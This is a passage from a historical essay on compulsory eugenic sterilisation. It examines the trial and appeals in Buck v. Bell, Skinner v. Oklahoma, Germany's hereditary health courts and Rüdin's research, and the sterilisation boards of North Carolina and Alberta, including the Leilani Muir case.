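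Eleven witnesses testified against Buck at the trial on 18 November 1924. Seven had never met her or would not give an opinion on her mental condition. Anne Harris, who did remember her, could recall little except that Buck had written notes to boys at school. Arthur Estabrook, who had done a follow-up study of the Jukes family for the Eugenics Record Office, reported on a field study of Buck's relatives.

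Laughlin sent a written deposition. He had never examined Buck and took his information from a letter by Priddy, who wrote that Buck had a record of "immorality, prostitution, and untruthfulness" and that her family belonged to the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class" of Southern whites. Priddy also wrote that it was impossible to get satisfactory data about the family, but Laughlin still drew conclusions about their heredity. The court received Priddy's opinions a second time, presented as the findings of a national expert.

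Lombardo later found much of the missing data in public records. Buck had attended school for five years and reached the sixth grade. In her second-to-last full year, a teacher wrote "very good" for her conduct and lessons and recommended her for promotion. She had also sung in church choirs. Priddy had suggested that Buck was illegitimate, but her parents married in 1896, ten years before her birth, and Lombardo found no record of a divorce.

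Buck's pregnancy, the main evidence of immorality, was the result of rape. She told Lombardo in 1982 that a nephew of her foster mother, Mrs Dobbs, had raped her in the summer of 1923. The Dobbses petitioned to have her committed while she was pregnant. They gave inconsistent accounts of when her supposed symptoms began. In one place they said it was when she was ten or eleven, and in another that they had noticed the symptoms since her birth, though she did not live with them until she was three or four.

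Carrie Buck's daughter Vivian went to school for two years and once made the honour roll. She died of an infectious disease in 1932, aged eight. One child's marks cannot disprove a claim about probabilities, but the state had offered Vivian as evidence for its claim. She was also the only direct check on the state's prediction about Buck's children, because sterilisation prevented Buck from having more.

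### The lawyer on her side

The Colony's board told Buck's guardian, Robert Shelton, to hire "some competent lawyer" for her appeal. Shelton chose Irving Whitehead, a boyhood friend of Strode. Whitehead had sat on the Colony's first board, where he regularly proposed the motions to approve Priddy's sterilisations, including those of the Mallorys. Two months before Buck arrived, the Colony had opened a building named partly after him. Strode negotiated Whitehead's fees, and the Colony paid them.

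Buck's lawyer, Whitehead, called no witnesses. His brief to Virginia's highest court was about eight pages long, while the brief by Strode, the Colony's lawyer, was forty-four. In December 1925, after losing there, Whitehead appeared with Strode before the board of the Colony, his client's opponent. According to the minutes, they told the board that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the US Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead lost on purpose. Earlier writers had thought him underpaid or ineffectual, but he collected more than $1,000.

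A real defence could have called Buck's teachers and asked the Dobbses why they wanted her gone. It could also have found a scientist to rebut Laughlin, such as Herbert Jennings, who had already submitted testimony to Congress disputing Laughlin's claims about immigrants.

Buck could also have used the Eugenics Record Office's own theory in her defence. Suppose that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive variant, that 1% of people were feeble-minded, and that Buck was one of them. Each of her children would inherit one copy of the variant from her, but would be feeble-minded only if the father passed on another. If he were drawn at random from the population, the chance of that would be 10%, so she would not be the "probable" parent of feeble-minded children. The chance would be higher if, as some eugenicists argued, feeble-minded people tended to marry one another, but the state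 would have had to show that.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Priddy died in January 1925, and his successor, John Bell, replaced him as the defendant. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) for a majority of eight. He described the notice, the hearing and the appeals, and found that officials had acted in "scrupulous compliance with the statute". He wrote that there was "no doubt" that Buck had received procedural due process.

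When Holmes considered whether the state could order the operation at all, he pointed to the legislature's general declarations about heredity and the lower court's findings about Buck. Given both, he wrote, the justices could not say as a matter of law that there were no grounds for sterilising her. The safeguards failed as a check here. The legislature had asserted a general rule, the Colony's board had applied it to Buck on its superintendent's word, and the county court had heard almost nothing to the contrary. The Supreme Court then treated their conclusions as established fact.

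Holmes then argued that a nation that could ask its best citizens for their lives could ask a lesser sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". For precedent he cited Jacobson v. Massachusetts, in which the Court had upheld compulsory vaccination against smallpox. He wrote that the principle was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Laughlin had suggested the comparison with vaccination in 1922. It is weak because vaccination leaves a person able to have children, it protects others from an infection that can spread within days, and the penalty for refusing it in Massachusetts was a five-dollar fine.

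Holmes ended the passage with "Three generations of imbeciles are enough", although even Priddy had not called any of the Bucks an imbecile. He dismissed the equal protection argument as the "usual last resort" of constitutional lawyers. He reasoned that a state could begin with the people in its institutions, and that each inmate it sterilised and released would make room for another. Justice Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons.

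Whitehead did not challenge the science until after the ruling, when he petitioned for a rehearing. He wrote that medical and sociological authorities all over the country denied the benefits of sterilisation, and he attacked the comparison with vaccination. The Court refused the petition in October 1927, and Bell sterilised Buck on the 19th of that month.

Lombardo thinks an honest defence might have saved Buck and even overturned the law. Saving Buck seems more likely than overturning the law, because Holmes deferred to the legislature as well as to the trial record, and the Colony could have chosen a new test case from seventeen others already approved. But better evidence would have made it much harder to present heredity as settled.

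### More laws and more operations

Twenty states passed sterilisation laws in the ten years after the decision, most closely modelled on Virginia's. In Virginia, Bell asked for money to pay a surgeon within a year, and by 1933 the Colony's board was calling sterilisation its most important function. According to the University of Vermont, Virginia's rate peaked in the 1930s at about 13 operations per 100,000 residents. The National Archives' *Virginia Sterilization Act* gives an estimate of 8,300 people sterilised under the law between 1927 and 1972.

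Lombardo puts the national total of sterilisations at about 60,000 and Wellerstein at more than 64,000, while Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* gives almost 70,000, about 20,000 of them in California. California's programme began in 1909, so not all of these operations resulted from the ruling.

After her operation Buck worked as a domestic servant under the Colony's supervision. She later married twice. People who met her in old age found her lucid and a keen reader. She died in 1983.

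### What Skinner v. Oklahoma changed

Fifteen years after Buck, the Court stopped Oklahoma from sterilising Jack Skinner. The state's 1935 law applied to people with three convictions for felonies "involving moral turpitude". Skinner had been convicted once of stealing chickens and twice of armed robbery. The jury in his sterilisation case had to decide only whether a vasectomy would harm his general health, and it found that it would not.

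In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the sterilisation order, though the justices gave different reasons. Justice William Douglas, writing for the Court, relied on equal protection. The law exempted embezzlers, so a man who three times broke into a coop and stole chickens could be sterilised, while a man who repeatedly kept chickens entrusted to him could not. Douglas wrote that there was not "the slightest basis" for thinking this legal distinction had any significance in eugenics. He called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man" and required courts to apply strict scrutiny to how a sterilisation law classifies people, a much more demanding standard than Holmes had used.

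Skinner's lawyers had also argued that science did not support the inheritance of criminality, but Douglas declined to rule on that. Chief Justice Harlan Stone thought it was the central problem and would have decided the case on due process. Stone wrote that the state had to give Skinner a chance to show that his criminal tendencies were not inheritable before it did him irreparable harm.

Stone's rule would have let people contest the prediction. Buck had already had that chance on paper, but it was of little use to her because her lawyer did not want to win.

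None of the justices overruled Buck. Douglas distinguished it on the ground that releasing sterilised patients made room for others, and Stone cited it as proof that a state could sterilise people after a proper inquiry. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that there were limits to "biological experiments" on a minority, yet he repeated the ruling's false family history, describing Buck as a case in which the condition "had persisted through three generations".

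### The decision's legal status

Virginia repealed the act in 1974, two years after the operations reportedly ended. According to Lombardo, an act of 1981, not 1979, removed the last hereditary wording from the state code. In Poe v. Lynchburg, a class action that reached a federal court in 1981, former patients complained that the Colony had not told them what their operations were. The court declined to reconsider whether the old law was constitutional because the Supreme Court had upheld it. A 1985 settlement paid for a publicity campaign and a confidential hotline, but not for surgery to reverse the operations.

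The Supreme Court has never overturned Buck, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's note to the Code of Virginia (1924). An encyclopedia entry, *Buck v. Bell*, says later opinions have "all but expressly abrogated" it. The strict scrutiny applied in Skinner would make a similar law very hard to defend, but lawyers still have to deal with Buck. In Klaassen v. Trustees of Indiana University, a later ruling quoted in vLex's *Buck v. Bell*, students cited Buck, a "rather infamous case", against their university.

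Virginia still allows compulsory sterilisation for reasons other than eugenics. The patient must be unable to give informed consent, need contraception, be unable to use any other method, and be permanently unable to raise a child.

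## Germany's hereditary health courts: doctors as informants and judges

Under Germany's sterilisation law of 14 July 1933, a court decided whom to sterilise, as Harry Laughlin's model law had proposed, but two of the three judges were doctors. Other doctors had to report patients to the authorities, testify about them and operate on them. Between 1934 and 1945, doctors sterilised 300,000 to 400,000 people under the law, several times as many as were sterilised in all the American states combined.

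### From report to operation

According to the English text in the Virginia Holocaust Museum's *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933), the law covered eight conditions: feeble-mindedness from birth, schizophrenia, manic depression, hereditary epilepsy, Huntington's disease, hereditary blindness, hereditary deafness and serious hereditary malformation. Serious malformation included severe cleft lip and palate, according to *History of Eugenics in Otorhinolaryngology*. Courts could also order people with severe alcoholism to be sterilised.

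The first clause of Germany's sterilisation law allowed sterilisation if medical experience gave a "great probability" that a person's children would have serious hereditary defects. The next clause classed everyone with a listed condition as hereditarily diseased. A court still had to find that a case of epilepsy or deafness was hereditary, but schizophrenia and manic depression counted as hereditary once diagnosed.

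A case usually began with a report to the local public health doctor. A regulation of 5 December 1933 required every licensed doctor, as well as midwives and others who treated or advised the sick, to report suspected cases. *400,000 Defectives Listed as Nazis Prepare to Sterilize All Incurables* (1934), an Associated Press story in The Austin Statesman, gives the penalty for failing to report as 150 marks, then about $55. The public health doctor decided whether to apply to the court for sterilisation. The head of an institution or the person concerned could also apply.

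Examiners tested people suspected of feeble-mindedness with a standard questionnaire that included school and general knowledge, so they could mistake poor schooling for a hereditary defect. Benzenhoefer and Ackermann (2015) point out in *Die Zahl der Verfahren* that the loose categories of feeble-mindedness and alcoholism gave doctors ample scope for "social diagnosis".

Each hereditary health court had a local judge, a public health doctor and a second doctor with expertise in eugenics. They decided by majority vote, so the doctors could outvote the judge. *Die Stellung des Arztes im Gesetze zur Verhütung erbkranken Nachwuchses*, an article of the period, notes that no earlier Reich law had made doctors judges. A public health doctor who had applied for a sterilization could not sit on the case, and nobody who had applied for it or judged the case could perform the operation. These rules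 stopped one doctor from filling several roles, but they added no one from outside the profession to question the medical evidence.

The court met in private. Doctors who testified had to speak "without consideration for professional secrecy", and hospitals had to supply information on demand. But the people who took part in the case had to keep it secret.

An appeal within one month postponed the operation. The public health doctor could also appeal if the court refused to order sterilisation. A higher court with the same mix of members gave the final ruling. In *Das Gesetz, das nicht aufhebbar ist*, a history of how West Germany treated the law, Herrmann and Braun write that these higher courts practically never decided in favour of the victims. After a final order, the operation had to go ahead even against the person's will. The police could use "direct force", and Herrmann and Braun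 describe coercion as routine.

The 1933 law did not list race as a ground for sterilisation. In 1937 officials broke even that law by secretly sterilising several hundred children whose mothers were German and whose fathers were soldiers of colour from the occupation of the Rhineland.

### How many people the courts sterilised

Doctors and others filed 388,400 reports in 1934 and 1935. Institution directors made 35% of them, public health officials 21% and other physicians 20%, according to the University of Oregon's summary of figures from the historian Henry Friedlander. The courts received 175,629 applications in those two years, or 45% of the number of reports. The summary's claim that two-thirds of the reports reached court works only if applications from 1936 are included.

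Benzenhoefer and Ackermann reproduce the interior ministry's totals for the first three years:

| Year | Applications to the courts | Sterilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 84,330 | 32,268 |
| 1935 | 91,299 | 73,174 |
| 1936 | 86,254 | 63,547 |
| Total | 261,883 | 168,989 |

According to Historydraft's *400,000 Germans to be sterilized*, the courts ordered sterilisation in 56,244 of 64,499 decisions in the first year, or 87%. Surgeons could not keep up, and many of these people had their operations in 1935. Feeble-mindedness was the ground for more than half of the early orders, schizophrenia for 25% and hereditary epilepsy for 14%.

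No complete national figures survive for later years. The historian Gisela Bock estimated about 360,000 sterilisations within Germany's 1937 borders, but didn't explain how she arrived at the wartime part. Benzenhoefer and Ackermann instead used nine courts with yearly figures for the whole period. Half of all cases at Bielefeld fell in the first three years, compared with more than 70% at Giessen. Scaling up from each court, they estimated between 366,000 and 528,000 cases nationally, with an average of 436,000. They assumed that between 64.5% and 70% of cases led to an operation, which gave about 294,000 sterilisations. They then added 10,000 to 20,000 for annexed territories, bringing the total to somewhat more than 300,000.

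Benzenhoefer and Ackermann acknowledge that the nine courts were not a representative sample, but readers can at least check their method. The familiar figure of 400,000 is at the top of the range and covers the whole period to 1945, including the war.

Estimates of deaths from sterilization differ much more. An official report in 1936 recorded 367 deaths among 81,994 women, or 0.45%. Herrmann and Braun, following Bock, put the total at 5,000 to 6,000 women and 500 to 600 men. If half of Bock's 360,000 were women, about 800 of them would have died at the official rate, while the higher estimate would mean that about 3% died.

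### Rüdin's "empirical hereditary prognosis"

Ernst Rüdin, a Swiss-born psychiatrist in Munich, helped write the law and in 1933 chaired the interior ministry's committee on racial hygiene. As early as 1910 he had argued that medical care for the insane distorted natural selection, according to *On human self-domestication, psychiatry, and eugenics*. He also developed *empirische Erbprognose* (empirical hereditary prognosis), a statistical method that other psychiatrists used for decades. It estimated the risk of mental illness in a patient's relatives from how often the illness occurred across many families, without knowledge of the genes involved.

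Rüdin made his name in 1916 with a study of 701 families of patients with dementia praecox, the older term for schizophrenia. *‘Almost nothing is firmly established’*, a history of heredity in mental health science, reports that Rüdin found that only 5% of the children were affected, not the 25% expected from a single recessive variant. He suggested that the illness might require two recessive traits, which would give ¼ × ¼, or about 6%, but he could not prove it.

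He then studied manic-depressive insanity, a diagnosis that roughly covered today's mood disorders. He wrote up the results between 1922 and 1925 but never published them. Kösters, Steinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Ernst Rüdin’s Unpublished 1922-1925 Study “Inheritance of Manic-Depressive Insanity”*, reconstruct his method from the manuscript:

1. He included all inpatients with the diagnosis at Munich's university clinic since 1904, whatever their family history. A second clinician, who did not know that history, checked the diagnoses. This gave 661 patients from 650 families.
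2. He left these patients out when counting ill siblings, because each family was in the sample only because it had an ill member. If two patients from one family had entered the sample separately, he counted both. Among families with two healthy parents, this gave 80 cases.
3. He corrected for age, since a healthy sibling might still fall ill. He put the period of risk at ages 14 to 68, and counted younger siblings as 0, those within the period as half and older ones as 1.

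For families with two healthy parents, the calculation was

risk = 80 ÷ (0 × 1,222 + 0.5 × 1,917 + 1 × 118) = 80 ÷ 1,076.5 = 7.43%

Rüdin compared his results with what Mendel's laws would predict.

| Group | Rüdin's estimate | Single-gene prediction | Three-gene model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' siblings, both parents healthy | 7.43% | 25% if recessive | 10.5% |
| Patients' siblings, one parent ill | 23.82% | 50% if dominant | 22.5% |
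| Both parents healthy, other relatives ill | 14.94% | – | 14.4% |
| Half-siblings | 1.42% | – | 3.3% |

Neither single-gene pattern fitted. Rüdin's collaborator Wilhelm Weinberg then calculated the proportions for increasingly complicated models, with up to twelve interacting variants, and Rüdin chose one with two recessive factors and one dominant one. But trying many models makes a chance fit likely, so the chosen model needed to be tested on new families.

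The study showed that mood disorders ran in families, and later research has repeatedly confirmed figures like Rüdin's. But relatives' diagnoses often rested on descriptions of odd behaviour, and the study, like the American pedigrees, could not separate heredity from home conditions. Its method also gave every sibling in a family the same risk, unlike a polygenic score.

These results did little to support the law, which required a "great probability" of serious defects in a person's children. Rüdin estimated that 24% of siblings with one ill parent would ever develop a mood disorder. That figure may overstate the risk to an ill person's children in general, because the sample left out families in which no child had fallen ill. Elsewhere in the manuscript he put the prevalence among patients' descendants at 30% to 35%, which is still a minority. He also concluded that he could not yet give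 a reliable prognosis for an individual.

Kösters and colleagues think Rüdin most likely withheld the study because its figures could not justify the eugenic measures he wanted. They also consider other explanations, including his political career and his doubts about the diagnoses. In *Ernst Rüdin and the State of Science*, a commentary on their paper, Yudell (2015) doubts that publication would have changed German policy, since Rüdin could have called the results preliminary and asked for larger samples.

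The 1933 law included manic depression in its list of conditions. In 1934 Rüdin published the official commentary on the law with Arthur Gütt of the interior ministry, the lawyer Falk Ruttke and others. To justify sterilising psychiatric patients, he relied on the 1916 study of dementia praecox and cited no later studies. He described the 1916 results as far more conclusive than he had before and extended them to other diagnoses.

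### Why doctors took part

The prominent psychiatrists Karl Jaspers, Oswald Bumke and Eugen Bleuler had objected to Rüdin's proposals. They argued that nobody had proved how mental illnesses were inherited, that outside factors affected their course, and that patients had a right to decide for themselves. The London psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis respected Rüdin's research but attacked the German law in an anonymous article in The Lancet in 1933.

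Nearly all of Germany's better-known geneticists, psychiatrists and anthropologists sat on a hereditary health court at some time, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The museum says the courts gave sterilisation "an aura of due process". Many doctors had come to believe that their duty was to the health of the *Volk*, the national community, more than to the individual patient. *Six Values Never to Silence* dates the rise of this idea to at least two years before Hitler took power.

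Doctors could also gain professionally. The Nazi state supported Rüdin's research institute because its work suited the regime, and Rüdin led the German society of neurologists and psychiatrists from 1935 to 1945. The dismissal of Jewish doctors in 1933 left many public posts vacant. *Historic review*, a history of child neurology, says that about half of the paediatricians in the German-speaking world were Jewish and immediately lost their civil service posts. These opportunities, and the fine for not reporting, made cooperation easier, but they do not show why any particular doctor took part.

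Rüdin also had contacts abroad. He became president of the International Federation of Eugenics Organizations, according to *Kallmann Syndrome*, a study of the psychiatrist Franz Kallmann. Kallmann held fellowships in Rüdin's department between 1929 and 1935 and later took its methods to the United States. In 1938 he published an article on schizophrenia and "eugenic procedure" in the American newsletter Eugenical News. The newsletter had already printed a translation of the German law in its 1933 article *Eugenical Sterilization in Germany*, from a text supplied by Germany's consul general in New York.

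The German law's list of conditions was narrower than Laughlin's, and by 1933 the US Supreme Court had upheld compulsory sterilisation in Buck v. Bell.

### Sterilisation and the killing of patients

In 1940 and 1941 the regime killed psychiatric patients and disabled people in a secret operation, Aktion T4. The killings continued in other ways, such as starvation in institutions. Grundl, in *Den Opfern ihre Geschichte zurückgeben*, puts the total number of victims at 300,000.

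Some doctors took part in both the sterilisation programme and the T4 killings. Werner Villinger, for example, sat on a hereditary health appeal court and later assessed patients for T4. Kösters and colleagues report that the detailed patient registers from Rüdin's studies later helped officials find people to sterilise or kill. Rüdin knew about T4 by the end of 1939. He had no direct part in planning or running it, but he supported research that included killing selected patients to examine their bodies, and he wrote of "euthanasia" as part of "therapeutic reform".

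The sterilisation law did not by itself lead to the killings, however. Denmark and many American states sterilised people without going on to kill them. In Germany, the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche and the jurist Karl Binding had called for killing "incurable" patients in 1920, thirteen years before the sterilisation law. *Mentally ill citizens as victims of violation of physical integrity and extermination* traces both their proposal and racial hygiene to related ideas about the burden of the sick. Sterilisation also had a published law and a court procedure, while T4 was secret.

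The court figures fell before the killings began, although Kösters and colleagues write that sterilisations declined only once the killings had started. Hamburg's court had 2,729 cases in 1937 and 1,020 in 1938. On 31 August 1939, the day before Germany invaded Poland, the interior ministry restricted new applications to people it considered especially likely to have children, and numbers fell again.

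### After 1945

The sterilisation courts closed after Germany's defeat. The Soviet authorities repealed the sterilisation law in their zone in 1946, but the Allied Control Council only suspended it. Prosecutors at Nuremberg had the law translated for their evidence collection (German History in Documents and Images, *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases*, 1933). Yet on 2 July 1947, in the case against Nazi jurists, an American tribunal ordered only that any future sterilisation law must protect the rights of those affected. According to Herrmann and Braun, the American military administration regarded eugenic sterilisation as an acceptable population policy rather than a typical Nazi injustice.

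Rüdin lost his post in 1945. A denazification panel classed him as marginally incriminated in 1949, and in 1950 he was downgraded to a "follower".

West Germany's compensation law of 1956 recognised people whom the Nazis had persecuted for their politics, race, faith or beliefs, but excluded people whom doctors had sterilised on hereditary grounds. In 1957 an official at the finance ministry defended this by pointing to similar laws in Sweden, Denmark, Finland and some American states. That year an office in Tübingen rejected one woman's claim because doctors had "objectively" established that she had a hereditary disease.

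In the former British zone, victims could ask a court to reopen their case, but the judges applied the 1933 law again, sometimes using the original documents. Some of the judges had sat on the sterilisation courts. In 1957 a court in Kiel rejected one man's request and signed its decision "Hereditary Health Court". A Kiel court overturned that decision in 1986 and became the first in West Germany to find that the 1933 law had violated the constitution.

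Parliament considered compensation in 1961. Its expert witnesses included Villinger and Hans Nachtsheim, a geneticist who had experimented on children with epilepsy. The experts defended the law's scientific basis, and one warned that payments would encourage "compensation neurosis". The committee decided against compensation. In a 1965 report, it estimated the cost at 1 to 1.25 billion marks and noted that up to 60% would go to people it described as insane, feeble-minded or severely alcoholic.

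Recognition came slowly, after campaigns by victims, psychiatrists and the Green Party:

- In 1980 the government offered single payments of 5,000 marks for hardship, without admitting a legal wrong.
- In May 1988 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, condemned the sterilisations as Nazi injustice, and victims became eligible for monthly payments. Two months later a Hamburg court reversed one man's sterilisation order, but only because a new psychiatric report found that he did not have a hereditary disease under the 1933 law.
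- In 1998 parliament annulled the courts' decisions.
- In 2007 it condemned the law itself but refused to declare it void, arguing that it had lapsed in 1949 wherever it conflicted with the constitution. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Ächtung nach 74 Jahren* (2007) had already observed that such a resolution would come too late for most of the victims.

Victims had also wanted to be recognised as people persecuted by the Nazi regime. In late January 2025, 91 years after the law took effect, the Bundestag voted unanimously to do so.

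## Eugenics boards in North Carolina, Alberta and Japan

Germany's hereditary health courts closed in 1945, but eugenics boards in North Carolina and the Canadian province of Alberta kept working into the 1970s. Japan, then under American-led occupation, passed a new eugenic sterilisation law in 1948 and kept it until 1996. In all three places, officials handled sterilisation as routine administration, with forms, meetings and annual totals. For comparison, Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, under laws that treated most operations as voluntary.

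| | North Carolina | Alberta | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of operations | 1929–1974 | 1929–1972 | 1948–1996 |
| Who decided | From 1933, a board of five state officials | A board of four, two of them physicians | A board in each prefecture, for patients who could not consent |
| Who brought cases | Heads of institutions, county welfare officials, families | Mainly mental hospitals and training schools | Doctors |
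| People sterilised | About 7,600 | 2,834 | About 25,000 |

### North Carolina: petitions from the welfare office

Surgeons sterilised 49 people under North Carolina's 1929 law. The state's supreme court struck the law down in February 1933, in Brewer v. Valk, because it gave people neither notice nor a hearing. By April the legislature had passed a new law that required both and created a Eugenics Board to run the process. Nichols's *Eugenics Board of North Carolina (1933–1977)* lists the board's members as the commissioner of public welfare, the secretary of the state board of health, the attorney general and the chief medical officers of two state hospitals. Three of the five came from the welfare and hospital services that sent the board its cases.

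The head of a prison or psychiatric institution could petition to have an inmate sterilised. The county superintendent of welfare could petition for people living at home, and families could also apply. The paperwork included a medical history and a "social history", with speculation about the person's promiscuity and likelihood of having children (North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources, *Eugenics Board historical marker*, 2023). According to the University of Vermont, the law covered people who were mentally ill, "mentally retarded" or epileptic. Officials usually took an IQ below about 70 as a sign of feeble-mindedness.

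An order needed three signatures, and the person it named could appeal to the county superior court and then to the state supreme court. The board's table of early meetings, reproduced in NCpedia's *Primary Source*, lists 236 new cases and 231 operations ordered, or 98%. *North Carolina Eugenics Task Force Recommends $50,000 Reparations for Survivors* (2012), a post on the blog Common Curator, puts the approval rate for the whole programme above 90%.

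In the late 1940s North Carolina's eugenics board acknowledged in its reports that it was probably sterilising too few people to change the population's heredity. The state responded by expanding the programme. In 1947 it raised the board's budget to pay for full-time staff, and in 1948 the board sent welfare and medical officials a manual encouraging them to refer more people.

Private donors also promoted sterilisation through the Human Betterment League, a non-profit in Winston-Salem. Its founders included the hosiery manufacturer James Hanes and Clarence Gamble, an heir to the Procter & Gamble fortune. The league published pamphlets praising sterilisation. The North Carolina Governor's Task Force's *Final Report to the Governor of the State of North Carolina* (2012) credits the league with increasing public, legislative and financial support for eugenics.

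Sterilisations in North Carolina rose from 1,606 in the 1940s to 2,983 in the 1950s, when most other states were scaling back their programmes. Over the whole period, 85% of the people sterilised were women and girls, and about 40% were aged ten to nineteen.

By then the official reasons had changed. Scientists had discredited the board's ideas about heredity by the 1940s, but policymakers continued to argue that sterilisation "protected" poor people and helped to break the cycle of poverty. This argument required only a forecast that a woman would have children she could not support, which a welfare official could make without a theory of genes.

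Black residents, about a quarter of the state's population, also made up a growing share of the people sterilised. *Autonomy Revoked*, an article in a student journal, puts their share at 23% in the 1930s and 1940s, 59% between 1958 and 1960, and 64% between 1964 and 1966. NCpedia connects the rise to minorities' growing access to welfare, which brought more of them to the attention of officials who could file petitions. A news article, *Thousands Sterilized, a State Weighs Restitution*, says that the programme was not designed to target minorities but affected Black people more because they were more often poor, less educated and from large rural families. These accounts may explain how officials came to know these families, but the officials still chose which of their clients to name in petitions.

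Social workers could also apply pressure. Hurley's *i've been thinking about elaine riddick* quotes an account of Nial Cox, a young Black woman whose family lived on welfare. A social worker threatened to remove her mother and siblings from the welfare rolls if the family refused sterilization. Her mother signed, facing the loss of her entire income.

The programme shrank in the early 1970s. In 1974 the legislature gave district courts the power to approve sterilisations, and in 1977 it abolished the board's successor, the Eugenics Commission, as unnecessary. Public acknowledgement took another 25 years. The historian Johanna Schoen gained access to the board's papers, including summaries of nearly 7,600 cases. Her research helped to inspire a 2002 series in the Winston-Salem Journal, according to UNC Press' *New E-book Short* (2012). The governor apologised after the series appeared.

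The legislature did not fund compensation until 2013, when it set aside $10 million. The Daily Tar Heel's *Forced sterilization compensation begins in NC* (2014) reported that the state received 786 claims and accepted 220. By 2018 each successful claimant had received about $45,500 in three payments, according to the Associated Press. The task force had estimated that 1,500 to 2,000 victims were still alive, so the scheme probably reached 11% to 15% of them. Some rejected claimants had been sterilized with the approval of social workers and judges who did not consult the board. Bypassing the board gave these victims even less protection than its procedure offered and left them without a board record to support a claim.

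### Alberta: the board that never refused

Alberta's Sexual Sterilization Act of 1928 originally covered patients whom a mental hospital was ready to discharge. The board could approve sterilization if it unanimously believed that the patient might otherwise pass on a disability. The patient had to consent, or a relative had to if the patient was incapable of consenting.

In 1937 Alberta's legislature removed the consent requirement for anyone classed as "mentally defective". It also added a second ground for sterilization, the risk of "mental injury" to the patient or the patient's children. Caulfield and Robertson explain in *Eugenic Policies in Alberta* that the board could now act without finding any risk of hereditary disease. A 1942 amendment extended the law to syphilis affecting the nervous system, some cases of epilepsy, and Huntington's disease.

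John MacEachran, a philosopher at the University of Alberta, chaired Alberta's eugenics board from 1929 to 1965. Most of its other members were doctors, psychiatrists or social workers. The members read a short summary of each case, usually interviewed the patient and generally decided the same day.

Grekul, Krahn and Odynak (2004), in *Sterilizing the “Feeble-minded”*, reconstructed the Alberta board's work from its minutes and surviving files. The board considered 4,785 cases and approved 99% of them. It deferred 60 decisions, of which it later approved 14, and never refused a case outright. The average case got at most about 13 minutes. Wahlsten (1997), in *Leilani Muir versus the Philosopher King*, says the time spent discussing a case fell from about an hour in the early years to five minutes or less after 1937.

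Even so, about 40% of the people whose sterilisation the board approved never had the operation. Wahlsten attributes this mainly to a shortage of resources during the Depression and the war. Grekul and colleagues point to consent, and their figures make a strong case:

| Condition attached to the board's approval | Share later sterilised |
|---|---|
| No consent needed | 89% |
| Patient's consent needed | 15% |
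| Consent of the patient and another person needed | 40–60%, depending on the conditions |

The groups differed in age, diagnosis and institution, so the gap does not measure the effect of consent exactly. But the board approved almost everyone in both groups, and most patients who could refuse seem to have done so, which protected far more people than the board's review did.

A diagnosis of mental deficiency took away the right to refuse sterilisation. The Provincial Training School in Red Deer, a residential institution for children and young people, gave that diagnosis to nearly everyone it brought before the board. As a result, teenagers made up less than 10% of Alberta's population but 38% of the people sterilised. Indigenous people were 2% to 3% of the population but 6% of the board's cases. Institutions classed 77% of these Indigenous patients as mentally defective, compared with 55%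 of all patients, and doctors eventually sterilised 74% of them, compared with 60% overall.

Women were also more likely to be sterilised. They were a minority of the patients in the main institutions but 58% of the people sterilised, and staff were twice as likely to bring a woman's case to the board as a man's.

The law did not always require staff to tell patients or parents about an operation. In November 1950 the board let superintendents decide whether to discuss the operation with them and whether to go ahead if they objected. At the same meeting, it told the superintendent to try to persuade a father who opposed his son's sterilisation. If the father took his son home anyway, the superintendent was to warn him that he would be responsible for any trouble the young man got into. Surgeons sterilised the son four months later.

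Scientific expertise on the board did not prevent obvious mistakes. Margaret Thompson, a medical geneticist, was a member from 1960 to 1962. The board approved the sterilisation of boys with Down syndrome, although doctors generally considered them infertile anyway. More than thirty years later, Thompson defended this in court as making "assurance doubly sure".

### What the trial showed about Leilani Muir's IQ test

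Leilani Muir entered the Red Deer school in July 1955, aged ten. Her mother, who had neglected her and wanted her out of the house, supplied all the information on the application. The school admitted Muir without an intelligence test. Her mother had to sign a form agreeing to sterilisation if the board advised it, and she signed in the name of her boyfriend, who had no legal authority over Muir. A month later the school learned that a psychiatrist who had seen Muir earlier suspected an emotional problem rather than "a primary mental deficiency".

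In November 1957, a week before her hearing, staff drove Muir to Calgary for an IQ test. She scored 64. The board received a summary that described her as a "Mental defective Moron" (Henry Goddard had coined "moron"), but also as a good reader who was doing very well in school. After a brief interview, the board approved her sterilisation, citing in its written order the danger that she would transmit her disability to her children. In January 1959 surgeons at the school removed her appendix and destroyed her fallopian tubes, having told her only about the appendix.

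Muir left the school in 1965, married, and spent years trying to find out why she could not conceive. In 1989 a psychologist in British Columbia tested her IQ again, and she scored 89. Scores commonly vary by a few points between tests, but a difference of 25 is too large to dismiss as ordinary error. Wahlsten blames the circumstances of the first test, which Muir took with a poor education, in a strange city, among unsympathetic staff. The children at the school knew that a trip to Calgary usually meant a hearing before the board.

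Muir sued the province, and the case went to a four-week trial in 1995. Justice Joanne Veit found that Muir had normal intelligence despite the score of 64, and that the school had wrongly confined her for a decade. In 1996 Veit awarded her C$740,780 in damages and C$230,000 in costs. Even an accurate score would not have supported the board's claim about heredity, because nobody had investigated the cause of Muir's difficulties.

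The board did not discover any of this. Two professors at the University of Alberta called the act "scientifically illiterate" in 1969, but the Social Credit party, in power since 1935, kept the law until it lost the 1971 election. The new government repealed the act the next year. The repeal's sponsor in the legislature cited the doubtful science, the weak clause meant to protect participants from lawsuits and, above all, human rights.

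After Muir's victory many others sued. Lexpert counts more than 950 claims by 1999, equal to about a third of the people sterilised. In 1998 the province tried to limit its liability by invoking a constitutional clause that lets governments override certain rights, but it withdrew the plan after a public outcry. It settled the remaining cases out of court. The provincial archives had destroyed more than 80% of the board's files in 1988, apparently to save storage costs, which left historians with less evidence.

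### Japan: a law that lasted until 1996

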